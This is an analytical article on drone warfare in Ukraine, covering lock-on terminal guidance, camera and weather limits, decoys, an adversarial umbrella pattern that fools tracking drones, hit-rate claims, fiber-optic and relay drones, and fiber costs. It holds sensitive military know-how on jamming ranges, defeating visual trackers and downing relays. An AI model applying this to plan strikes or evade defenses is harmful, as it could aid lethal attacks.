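| 200 m | 8 s | 11 m |
| 450 m | 18 s | 25 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 s | 56 m |

The first row matches The Economist's estimate of the range of most tactical jammers. At that range, lock-on takes very little control away from the pilot, who would hardly have had time to react anyway. The last row matches the lock-on range the Kolibri's makers claim. Longer lock-on ranges help a pilot who expects to lose his link early, but they also allow the drone to fly longer without his control.

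These times are for a stationary target. If the marked truck is driving away at 40 km/h, or about 11 m per second, the drone gains on it by only 14 m per second. The drone then needs 32 seconds to close the 450 m, during which the truck travels 360 m. By then the truck may have left an empty road and entered a village, and the locked-on drone will have followed it there. A drone that held its last course would have missed the truck.

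### Bad cameras and bad weather

Lock-on depends on the camera, which is often poor on an FPV drone. If the image is 720 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, at 500 m it takes in a strip 1,000 m across, so each pixel covers about 1.4 m. At that distance, a 7 m tank seen from the side is about five pixels long, and a standing person is less than one pixel wide. At 100 m, the tank is about 25 pixels long and the person is about two pixels wide.

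Five pixels may be enough to follow a dark blob on a pale field, but they are very few for recognizing it. This helps explain why published ranges disagree. CSIS reported in early 2025 that recognition ranges had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. In May, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and its performance on front-line drones mediocre. He said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 m and that the drones had trouble following moving ones.

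Some of this gap probably comes from differences in cameras, since higher resolution or a narrower view puts more pixels on the target. The manufacturer also said that terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances. Marketing may explain some of the gap too. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected it was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. The makers' claims for the Kolibri also need careful reading, because with the example camera, a one-square-meter object 1 km away would be smaller than a single pixel. The drone either has much better optics or recognizes such small objects only once it is closer.

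Rain makes a drone's already poor camera image worse. At a training field in western Ukraine, a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone costing about a million dollars, photographed a parked civilian car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which was supposed to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred the D4's lens soon after launch and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, the Kyiv Independent reported. Its operators did not intervene, and it eventually corrected itself and found the car. This was a good result for a test, but on a real mission the drone would have been armed while it flew in the wrong direction.

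A lock can fail in clear weather too. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armored vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute also mentions reports of other faults in the Lancet's lock-on mode that winter. The footage can't show what caused the miss. A tracker that had drifted onto the background would produce this kind of miss, but a steering fault might too.

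### Decoys, striped paint and people

With lock-on, a decoy first has to fool the pilot. If he marks a wooden tank, the software will guide the drone to it, as designed. A decoy can cause a software error only if the software also does some target recognition.

CSIS found that recognition software could counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided that developers kept updating it with new images from the front. Euromaidan Press reports that, according to Ukraine's defense ministry, the ministry's software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Both claims are plausible. A wooden tank has no warm engine, but a drone needs a thermal camera to detect that, since a daylight camera captures only shape and texture. The ministry's description of the system includes no test results.

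Some Russian units have painted vehicles with bold zebra stripes, apparently to fool the targeting software. Experts quoted by Euromaidan Press say this should confuse neural networks trained on the usual shapes and camouflage patterns. The stripes probably wouldn't help against a simple pixel tracker, and might even make tracking easier, because a high-contrast pattern is easy to find again in the next frame.

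Russian troops have also set up pickup trucks with mock machine guns and uniformed mannequins along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says the decoys are probably meant to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work.

People are the hardest targets for the software to identify. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that it could tell a tank from a human, "but not more than that". It could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the training data. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of drone footage since 2022, but most of it comes from cheap analog cameras. Better cameras would help only so much, because a soldier and a farmer may wear similar clothes, and the two armies drive many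 of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the flight to match, but doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does.

A drone's inability to recognize civilians or surrendering soldiers matters less under lock-on, because the pilot has already judged that the figure in the trench is an enemy soldier. It becomes a problem if the lock slips to somebody else or the situation changes after the link fails. In theory, a drone could break off its attack when a civilian walks into the frame or the soldier raises his hands, but that would require the kind of recognition that Bondar says doesn't exist yet.

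### Fooling a tracker with an umbrella

The best public experiments on deceiving camera-based tracking used consumer drones. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studied drones that follow a person automatically, a feature that DJI and others sell for filming. The tracking software takes a reference picture of the person, searches each new frame for the best match and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box centered in the image and moves forward or back to keep it the same size, which holds the drone at a steady distance from the person.

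The researchers designed a printed umbrella pattern that attacks the second of these controls. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the software draws too small a box, so the drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches and the umbrella fills more of the picture, so the team tested it in flight, where each movement of the drone changed the camera's next image.

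The umbrella succeeded every time against a drone that Xie and colleagues had built themselves, with tracking software they knew in full. It pulled the drone close enough for someone to catch it with a net, attack its sensors or make it crash. They then tried the umbrella on three commercial models, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without inside knowledge of the software, and captured or crashed these too.

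The experiments show that a printed pattern can make a tracker misjudge where an object is or how large it is. Pulling an attack drone closer would be no defense, since it is already trying to fly into its target, but a different pattern might push the tracker's bounding box off the target. Earlier studies misled trackers in that way, though often with props such as television screens and projectors that are impractical outdoors.

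It's doubtful how much of this would work at the front. The tests concentrated on drones within 20 m of the person. With the example camera above, an umbrella 1 m across would be smaller than one pixel at 450 m and about 18 pixels wide at 20 m. A drone flying at 25 m per second covers 20 m in 0.8 seconds, which leaves very little time to turn it away. A pattern covering the roof of a truck would be visible from farther away.

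The attacker also benefits from knowing the software. Xie and colleagues assumed at first that an attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its software. Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs to prevent this, according to CSIS, but many build on open-source models that anyone can study.

Xie and colleagues considered it a weak attack merely to make a filming drone lose its target, because the operator can select the target again. Losing the target matters more for an attack drone that has lost its link, because no operator can reselect it.

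### When the lock itself fails

A drone that loses its lock after losing the link has neither a pilot nor a target. What it does next depends partly on whether its software detects that the lock is gone. A tracker like the one Xie and colleagues describe produces several possible matches for each frame, gives each a confidence score, and picks the highest. Even when the target is completely hidden, one match still scores highest, and the drone will follow it unless the designers have set a minimum score. The Lancet that hit the debris may have done something like this.

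If the software registers that it has lost the target, the drone's response depends on what its designers chose, as it does for a lost link. When a tree has hidden a truck, flying straight on for half a second makes sense, because the truck will probably reappear and the drone covers only about 12 m in that time at 25 m per second. If the truck is still missing after several seconds, though, a drone that stays on course will hit whatever lies at the end of it. The drone could search for the target again, but software that recognizes only classes of object may then lock onto a different truck. Cutting the motors avoids attacking the wrong truck, but it abandons the strike and drops a live charge on whoever is below.

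Velhan explains what a TFL-1 drone does when its link fails, but doesn't cover the loss of its lock on the target. The D4 in the rain flew on and recovered, but it had 20 minutes to do so, while an FPV drone that loses its lock 100 m from the target has four seconds to recover.

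## Who uses lock-on, and how much does it raise hit rates?

Russian and Ukrainian crews have both flown FPV drones with lock-on since early 2024. In 2024, these were probably around 1 percent or less of the drones Ukraine bought. Orders have since grown, and one in 2026, reportedly paid for by Germany, was for 50,000 drones. Companies that sell the software claim it makes two to four times as many strikes succeed. The gain is probably smaller for a good pilot, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison.

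### The first strikes with lock-on

Russia advertised the technology first. The Institute for the Study of War dates Russia's first use of machine vision to the second half of 2023, on the Lancet-3. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, a Ukrainian investigation, found no real confirmation of the Russian claims beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. Combat footage suggested that Lancets could hit artillery and rocket launchers, but an operator can steer a Lancet onto a howitzer by hand, so the footage is weak evidence of automated guidance. By February 2024 Western experts were questioning how automated the Lancet really was. Russia then seems to have given up on the feature, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025).

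The earliest report of lock-on in a small FPV drone is also about a Russian drone. On 6 January 2024, Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with machine vision.

Ukraine followed within three months. In late March, Serhii Sternenko posted footage from the 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades in which a drone locks on, loses its control link because of Russian jamming and still hits its target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing*. This is probably the video that The War Zone thought might only show a drone holding its last course. Sternenko used it to launch a $1.2 million appeal for more than 1,300 such drones, or up to $920 each. That is well above the $500 or so that Jajcay's team spent per sortie, though some of Sternenko's drones were night or fixed-wing models.

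In early April, the Ukrainian drone commander known as Magyar took apart a captured Russian drone with a lock-on module. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* reports that it carried an Orange Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and an antenna tuned to avoid the frequencies of ordinary trench jammers. Ukrainian jamming had brought the drone down anyway, perhaps because its pilot hadn't marked a target yet. Magyar argued that the module dealt with the main cause of failure and let a beginner perform like an experienced pilot, for a modest extra cost.

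Later that month the Wild Hornets, a group of Ukrainian volunteer engineers, showed an FPV drone whose software drew green outlines around people before the operator had chosen anyone. When he locked on to someone, that person's outline turned red. Earlier Ukrainian videos had shown only the lock. A comparable feature is now on the market. The AURA module for the Kolibri 10 Advance draws rectangles around possible targets and the operator confirms the attack, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The module's makers say two brigades tested it successfully in combat, but UA.News gives no hit rate.

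### Why lock-on stayed rare

The Ukrainian state announced its first purchase of FPV drones with terminal guidance in August 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said in Forbes Ukraine's *Україна проводить тендер на закупівлю 10 000 дронів із донаведенням* that by November the state had contracted 3,000 and opened a tender for 10,000 more. Even if all 13,000 count towards 2024, they make up about 0.65 percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense that the true total could be much higher than the 10,000 she had confirmed. Volunteers such as Sternenko were also buying drones.

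Bondar estimated in March 2025 that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it would buy that year, or about a million. No public count shows how close it came, but accounts from that summer suggest it was far from that number.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. Both sides had trouble with the software and had focused on fiber-optic drones, which were simpler and worked immediately. Russia was still pursuing lock-on, and in May its developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that completes the strike after an operator has chosen the target. Frontliner dates the widespread use of guidance modules in Russian drones to 2024, but the institute's assessment was made closer to the events and is more cautious.

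In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet* (June 2025), Dmytro, a soldier in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems battalion, says his side rarely saw AI drones because they were too expensive. Others said the targeting worked poorly in hills and forests and best over flat, open ground. By June 2025, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were working on guidance systems.

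The Fourth Law's TFL-1 reached the front in 2025. The 58th Brigade started flying it in March, and the company presented it publicly in July. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha, which covered the presentation, printed an endorsement from the brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk. About 20 brigades were using TFL-1 by November, according to Le Monde, as relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV.

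The Kyiv Independent, probably writing in late 2025, called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of lock-on. That is hard to reconcile with Pavlov and Hunder's report in November that Ukraine had dozens of such systems and had put some of them in thousands of drones. Even if 40 systems had each gone into 5,000 drones, a generous assumption, the total of 200,000 would have been only about 7 percent of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's defense minister expected the army to receive that year (UNN's *3 мільйони FPV-дронів поставили Силам оборони у 2025 році* (2025)).

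### The larger orders of 2026

In July 2026 the American company Auterion announced that it and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall would supply 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with terminal guidance. Deliveries had already begun, according to a summary of the press release by the Russian state agency TASS (*Auterion, Skyfall to deliver 50,000 AI-powered Shrike FPV drones to Ukraine*), which also cites earlier Reuters reporting that Germany was paying about €90 million. Germany has also ordered more than 5,000 longer-range AI-guided drones from Auterion and its Ukrainian partner Airlogix, due by mid-2027 at a reported cost of about €300 million (*Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026)).

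The order for 50,000 Shrikes is nearly four times the size of the 2024 state orders combined, but would be only about 1 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to build in 2026. As of June 2026, Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones that year, more than 65 percent of them FPV, according to figures from The Times relayed by Charter97, a Belarusian news site.

Other drones with lock-on were in use by then. The Hornet used it at medium range, and Ukraine's defense ministry praised the LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones; the drone's operator controls only its speed during the final approach (UNIAN). Dmytro's old battalion, by now a regiment, had also come to find the technology more useful. Its analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko called target lock "very useful" because operators often lost their signal before impact.

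The Fourth Law's own figures have grown too. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech sector scales internationally* (2026) reports that more than 70 Ukrainian units use the company's autonomy in combat, and that the merged company's AI and cameras fly on "hundreds of thousands" of drones. The second figure may include drones that carry an Odd Systems thermal camera but have no lock-on, so we can't tell from it how many have the TFL-1.

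The broadest indicator is a September 2026 report by Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense-technology platform, that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. Brave1 didn't give the number of hits. If lock-on accounted for 1 percent of all drone hits in January and the total stayed the same, a tenfold rise would bring its share to about 10 percent.

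Total drone hits were probably rising as well. Ukraine recorded 819,737 in 2025 (Interfax-Ukraine), or about 68,000 a month, and more than 181,000 in May 2026 alone (LB.ua). The counting rules may have changed between the two counts, but part of the tenfold rise could reflect more drones flying. Lock-on has clearly spread in 2026, though there is no reliable figure for the share of drones that have it.

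### The published hit rates

The main performance claims all come from the Ukrainian side or from people who interviewed it.

| Source and date | Sample | Without lock-on | With lock-on | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews with military organizations and companies | 10–20% | 70–80%; often one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine | Independent, but its interviewees use or sell the drones |
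| The Fourth Law's founder in the Kyiv Independent, probably late 2025 | One unnamed brigade, preliminary results | 20% | 80% | Sells the module |
| First unit to try the TFL-1, in Inshe TV, November 2025 | 10 launches | Not given | 10 hits | Customer; ordered 30 more |
| 412th Nemesis Brigade, in Inshe TV, November 2025 | 20 launches | Not given | About half succeeded | Customer; bought 100 |
| The pilot Mex in Pavlov and Hunder, November 2025 | One strike at 20 km | He says a hit was impossible | Hit an apparent tank | User |
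| Makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance, in Channel 24, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | Two to four times as many successful missions | Sell the drone and module |
| Brave1 in RBC-Ukraine, September 2026 | Seven makers, up to three attempts each | Not tested | Six makers hit at least twice | Promotes the technology |

The CSIS figures are the best known. Bondar writes that interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on them, so they are a shared estimate by people who know the drones well, not a measurement. The figure for drones per target follows from the hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence. At a 12 percent hit rate, a crew needs about eight drones per hit (1 ÷ 0.12), and at 75 percent it needs about 1.3.

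CSIS also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which doesn't quite match its own percentages. An increase from 20 to 70 percent is 3.5-fold, while one from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold. The multiple depends heavily on the initial hit rate.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company claims a "two- to fourfold" increase in hit rates but doesn't explain the range. The top of it may come from his example of one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. Bondar's warning to the Kyiv Independent about marketing is relevant to these claims, although she wasn't talking about hit rates in particular. It also applies to her own study, since some of the people who confirmed its figures were selling the technology.

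The two TFL-1 results from the front are more useful because they give the number of launches. All ten of the first unit's drones hit their targets, including some in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the signal. But a drone with a true hit rate of 74 percent would score ten out of ten about once in every 20 such series (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The Nemesis result is lower. If the true rate were 75 percent, the middle of the CSIS range, a brigade would get ten or fewer hits from 20 launches only about one time in 70. Either Nemesis flew harder missions than the people Bondar interviewed, or 70 to 80 percent is too high for ordinary combat.

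Brave1 and the defense ministry's armaments directorate ran the closest thing to a standard test, in which every maker flew the same scenario. A multirotor drone carrying at least 2 kg had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 m away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a maker needed two hits in at most three attempts.

This standard is fairly forgiving. A module that hits with probability p passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, so one that hits only half the time still passes half the time. But if all seven modules had been that unreliable, the chance of six or more passing would have been only about 1 in 16. The makers' modules therefore probably hit moving targets more than half the time, at least on a test range. In May 2025 the manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets at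 500 m, so the technology has improved since then. The test didn't include unguided drones for comparison, so it can't show how much lock-on raises hit rates.

### How large can the gain be?

A crew that hits more than 25 percent of the time can't improve fourfold, because that would take it past 100 percent. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, a hit rate of 75 percent would be only a 1.5- to 2.5-fold improvement.

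Jajcay's count allows a rough estimate of how much lock-on could help a competent team. Complete protection from enemy jamming would have raised his team's success rate from 43 to about 62 percent, a factor of 1.4. If half of the jammed drones had lost their link before the pilot could mark a target, lock-on would have raised the rate to only about 53 percent. That is close to what Nemesis reported, though the two units may have counted success differently.

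A larger gain has to come from something other than resisting jamming, and CSIS suggests two sources. The first is that software on board the drone avoids the delay in video and commands, which can reach two to three seconds. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 m in that time, so a pilot steers towards a place it has already left. The second is that lock-on reduces the skill needed. FPV drones are hard to fly by hand, but soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. Lock-on should therefore help beginners much more than experts, and a doubling or more of the hit rate is believable for a new pilot in a heavily jammed sector.

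Lock-on can also allow strikes that would otherwise have almost no chance of succeeding. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that without the guidance system his crew "simply could not hit" the apparent tank 20 km away. He is probably right, even without jamming. If the pilot's antenna is on a 4 m mast and the ground is perfectly smooth, a drone at that distance drops below the radio horizon when it descends to about 8 m, even allowing for the slight bending of radio waves by the atmosphere. Trees or hills would block the signal sooner. Colonel Shevchuk, who commands the 58th Brigade, also said the TFL-1 showed its advantages best on special missions. An average hit rate can hide this benefit, because crews that use lock-on for harder targets will miss more often.

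### Who flew the drones, and what they counted

Three of the units that tried lock-on early or helped test it were in the defense ministry's top ten drone units for 2025, published by Interfax-Ukraine: the 63rd Brigade's drone unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade and Nemesis. The 63rd had appeared in Sternenko's video in March 2024, and the 3rd Assault Brigade tested the AURA module. Good units probably get new equipment first, and they would have hit more than average without it. Comparing their hit rates with the army's usual 10 to 20 percent would therefore attribute to lock-on some of the effect of their pilots' skill.

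The meaning of a "hit" also varies. Jajcay's team could have reported a success rate of 20 to 30 percent if it included the missions it turned down, 43 percent if it counted only drones that hit and exploded, or 53 percent if it also counted those that hit but failed to explode. A company that calculated its baseline the first way and its own product's rate the third way could claim to have doubled the hit rate without changing anything. Crews also expect drones with lock-on to strike within a "reasonable radius", so some may count a near miss that damages a tank as a hit.

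The hit rate also depends on which launches are counted. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones, loses 40 before the pilots can mark a target, and hits with 48 of the remaining 60. Its hit rate is 80 percent of the drones that locked on but only 48 percent of those it launched. The makers don't specify which rate their "two- to fourfold" figure refers to. The rate per drone launched is more useful to a commander deciding how many to send.

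Ukraine's official statistics aren't enough to determine how much lock-on raises hit rates. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to LB.ua. Crews therefore have more reason to record hits than failed launches. All 819,737 hits counted in 2025 had video confirmation, which can be harder to get with lock-on, because a drone that has lost its video link can't send the pilot footage of its impact and another drone has to film it.

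A fair test of lock-on would be relatively simple. Crews could fit identical drones with lock-on, toss a coin before each launch to decide whether to use it, and count every launch. If lock-on raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, about a dozen launches with it and a dozen without would usually be enough to show it. Detecting an improvement from 43 to 60 percent would take around 130 of each, which a busy brigade could still manage. But commanders may reasonably refuse to launch some drones in combat without an aid they believe works.

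### Three plain drones or one with lock-on

Dmytro of the 413th told Homeland Security News Wire that he would rather have three standard drones than one with onboard AI. If each standard drone had a 43 percent chance of hitting, like those of Jajcay's team, and their failures were independent, at least one of the three would hit 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.57³), slightly more than the 75 percent for a single lock-on drone.

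But the failures often aren't independent. A working jammer on the tank that covers the drones' frequency can bring down all three, and a crew with a single lock-on drone would then have a better chance. Dmytro's preference makes the most sense where jamming is patchy or most failures have other causes.

The price difference between guided and manual drones varies widely by product. If the TFL-1 adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, as The Fourth Law says, a team that hits 43 percent of the time would need to hit only 47 to 52 percent of the time to get as many hits for its money. An AI-equipped Shrike costs about $2,000, against $400 for the manual version, according to Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026), which relays Ars Technica. The chip that runs the guidance costs only $18, so other things must account for most of the difference,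 perhaps other hardware, software licences and support.

At five times the price of a manually guided drone, a drone with lock-on lowers the drone cost per hit only if the manual version hits less than 20 percent of the time. A buyer might still choose lock-on to save pilots' time, or because a target such as a truck may drive away before a second attempt.

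## Can fiber-optic cables, relay drones or better radios keep the operator in control?

Lock-on lets a drone finish its attack after it loses its link to the pilot. Both armies have also tried to keep that link working, using fiber-optic cables, relay drones, radios that are harder to jam and satellite terminals. If the link holds all the way to the target, the pilot can steer the drone or call off the strike almost until impact.

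### Fiber-optic drones

A fiber-optic drone carries a reel of glass fiber that unwinds as it flies. The fiber connects the drone to the pilot's ground station, carrying commands out and video back as pulses of light. Because the reel is on the drone, the fiber can lie where it falls, and the drone doesn't have to drag kilometers of it through fields and trees.

Jammers can't disrupt a fiber-optic link because it doesn't use radio, and a hill between the pilot and the target doesn't block it. Ordinary glass fiber loses about 5 percent of the light per kilometer, so about a tenth is left after 50 km, enough for the receiver.

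A fiber-optic cable also gives the pilot a better picture. At an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Kateryna Bondar said the connection was far better than any wireless one. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone often loses the picture just as the drone gets close enough for him to recognize the target, but a pilot using a cable keeps it. If he sees that the truck he is targeting is an ambulance when the drone is 100 m away and flying at 25 m per second, he has four seconds to turn it aside.

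These drones are also hard to detect. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* notes that they can evade the many counter-drone systems that search for radio emissions.

### From Kursk to the whole front

Both armies first used fiber-optic attack drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*, but Russia was first to use them in large numbers. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Ukraine fielded its first in December 2024. By then Russian crews had been flying theirs in Kursk for about four months.

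Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and depended on a single supply route from Sumy to Sudzha. Russian crews knew roughly where the next truck would appear, and a jammer on the truck couldn't stop a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that a disproportionate share of Russia's fiber-optic strike videos up to September 2025 came from this small sector. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did. A Ukrainian medic said fiber-optic drones watched every route until the supply system collapsed. Ukraine withdrew from Kursk in March 2025.

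Neither figure isolates the effect of the cable, because Russian bloggers chose which videos to post and the vehicle losses include those caused by artillery, bombs and radio-controlled drones. The medic's account is still believable, since an army that depends on one road and protects its trucks with jammers is close to an ideal target for fiber-optic drones.

Russia then moved the drone units from Kursk to the Pokrovsk front. A Ukrainian captain there told The Dispatch (*Ukraine Scrambles to Catch Up on the Drone Front*) that Kyiv had not set up central production and that only certain formations had fiber-optic drones, which they built themselves. In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia was ahead in quantity and range (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

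Ukraine caught up quickly. Its state procurement agency delivered 374,000 fiber-optic drones to its forces in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about one in eight of the 3 million FPV drones the defense minister expected the army to receive that year. The agency delivered about 344,000 more in less than four months of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would pass a million, roughly a quarter to a third of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to build in 2026. But some of the early deliveries may have been late orders from 2025, and the price of fiber was rising fast.

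Russia's share is harder to estimate. A Ukrainian brigade cited by the Institute for the Study of War observed that Russian forces near Kharkiv still flew mostly radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked trained operators.

### Weight, snags and broken cables

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, lists cables of 5, 10, 20 and up to 40–50 km. The Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones released footage in December 2025 of what it said were strikes at up to 50 km, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* reported. Weight and price limit the length more than the signal does. Coated fiber is about a quarter of a millimeter thick and weighs roughly 67 g per kilometer, which gives these approximate figures, not counting the reel itself:

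| Length of fiber | Weight | Cost at $4 per km | Cost at $29 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.7 kg | $40 | $290 |
| 20 km | 1.3 kg | $80 | $580 |
| 30 km | 2.0 kg | $120 | $870 |
| 50 km | 3.4 kg | $200 | $1,450 |

A drone that can lift 3 kg has about 2.3 kg left for its warhead and reel when it carries 10 km of fiber, but only 1 kg when it carries 30 km. Makers can use bigger drones, and Bondar said FPV frames had grown to 13 inches by 2024–2025 to carry extra equipment. The same trade-off applies to fixed-wing drones. The Institute for the Study of War cites Serhii Beskrestnov's view that a cable on the Russian Molniya would reduce its warhead and range but let it strike up to 20 km away.

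The cable can catch on a branch or a fence, tangle in the drone's propellers or break under a passing vehicle. It also restricts how the pilot can fly, because looping around a tree can trap the fiber. The manufacturer 3DTech told RBC-Ukraine that the drones were often unreliable, especially in bad weather (*Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*). There are no public figures for how many cables break.

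Makers publish very little about what a fiber-optic drone does when its cable snaps. The fiber normally feeds commands to the same kind of flight controller that a radio-controlled drone uses, so the drone probably follows its lost-link default, which for an ordinary FPV drone means falling. The pilot also loses his video immediately. Hovering to wait for the link makes even less sense than it does under jamming, which may stop, because a broken fiber won't reconnect. A drone with a second link by radio could carry on, as could one with lock-on if the pilot had already marked a target.

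A drone on a fiber-optic cable can still be hit or caught. Soldiers near Kharkiv told RBC-Ukraine that they stretch nets or wire across roads to entangle low-flying drones, or wait in ambush with shotguns. These defenses work equally well against a drone with lock-on.

### The price of fiber

In early 2026 the price of optical fiber rose from about $4 or $5 per kilometer to $20, and sometimes $30. AI data centers and the war had both pushed up demand. Yevhen Sukhinin, the founder of Ptashka Drones, told the Ukrainian defense publication Oboronka that his company had paid for a batch at $5 per kilometer. After making it, the Chinese factory gave the company a choice between paying $20 more per kilometer and taking a refund, according to EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*.

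Manufacturers with fixed-price contracts risked losing money on each drone. At the end of March, Ukraine's procurement agency began signing amendments that let the contract price change with the cost of fiber. This protected deliveries but moved the extra cost to the state. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that prices were still near $30 in November and that the head of the drone maker TAF Industries said the fiber for a 30 km drone could cost almost $1,000.

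Both sides depend on China, which makes more than half of the world's optical fiber. Ukrainian drones destroyed production at Russia's only fiber plant in April and May 2025. Since then Russia has bought fiber centrally and in bulk, while hundreds of Ukrainian companies and intermediaries compete for the available supply.

Published figures for fiber supplies are unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that in August 2025 Ukraine obtained 72 miles of fiber from Chinese suppliers and Russia 328,000. Seventy-two miles would fill about a dozen 10 km reels, but Ukraine's army received an average of 31,000 fiber-optic drones a month that year. The figure must exclude most of the fiber that reached Ukraine, probably because much of it arrived through European intermediaries.

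Estimates of total demand also look too high. UA.News cites analysts at a Chinese investment bank who expected drones to use 146 million km of fiber in 2026. At 20 km each, that would supply 7.3 million drones. According to the same article, Ukraine and Russia planned to build only 6.5 million FPV drones of all kinds.

The rise in fiber prices has made lock-on cheaper by comparison. A TFL-1 lock-on module costs $70, according to the Kyiv Independent. That would have bought 17 km of fiber at $4 per kilometer, enough for most front-line strikes, but buys only 2.4 km at $29.

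### Relay drones

A relay drone flies high between the pilot and the attack drone and passes signals between them. An FPV drone can serve as the relay, but a fixed-wing drone can stay up longer. Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment pairs its RAM-2X and Bulava attack drones with Shark and Leleka reconnaissance drones, which find targets and relay the signal, according to *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026).

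A relay is most useful when the attack drone comes down behind trees or buildings. If a row of 15 m trees again stands 100 m in front of the target, a relay needs at least 15 m of height for every 100 m of distance from the target to have a direct path to the ground there. A relay at 300 m must come within 2 km of the target, while one at 1,000 m can stay almost 7 km away. A relay at 300 m directly above a pilot 10 km from the target hardly helps, because the attack drone would still lose its direct path about 12 m above the ground, compared with 15 m without the relay.

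Moving the transmitter closer to the attack drone also strengthens the signal. At 2 km, the drone receives 25 times as much power as it would from the same transmitter at 10 km. If a jammer is as powerful as the relay's transmitter but has to spread its noise over 900 MHz, while the control link needs only 1 MHz, a pilot transmitting from 10 km away loses the link once the drone is about 330 m from the jammer. With a relay 2 km away, the link lasts until about 67 m. A drone flying toward the jammer at 25 m per second would then be without control for less than 3 seconds instead of 13.

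But the relay's height also gives enemy jammers a clear path to it. If the relay is 2 km from a jammer and 8 km from the pilot, and both transmit at the same power, the jammer's noise reaches the relay 16 times stronger than the pilot's commands. An antenna pointed at the pilot can shut out much of this noise.

The enemy can also shoot down the relay. It has to circle within a few kilometers of the target, and its transmissions help the enemy locate it. Both sides already have interceptor drones that hunt reconnaissance aircraft, and these can also attack one working as a relay, such as a Shark. If the relay goes down, every attack drone using it loses its link at once.

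The risk is especially clear with a mothership, a large drone that carries small attack drones to the target area, releases them and relays their signals. Bondar described a new Ukrainian fixed-wing model that could carry up to six FPV drones. A single hit on it could cut the link to all six, leaving them to do whatever they were programmed to do when they lose contact.

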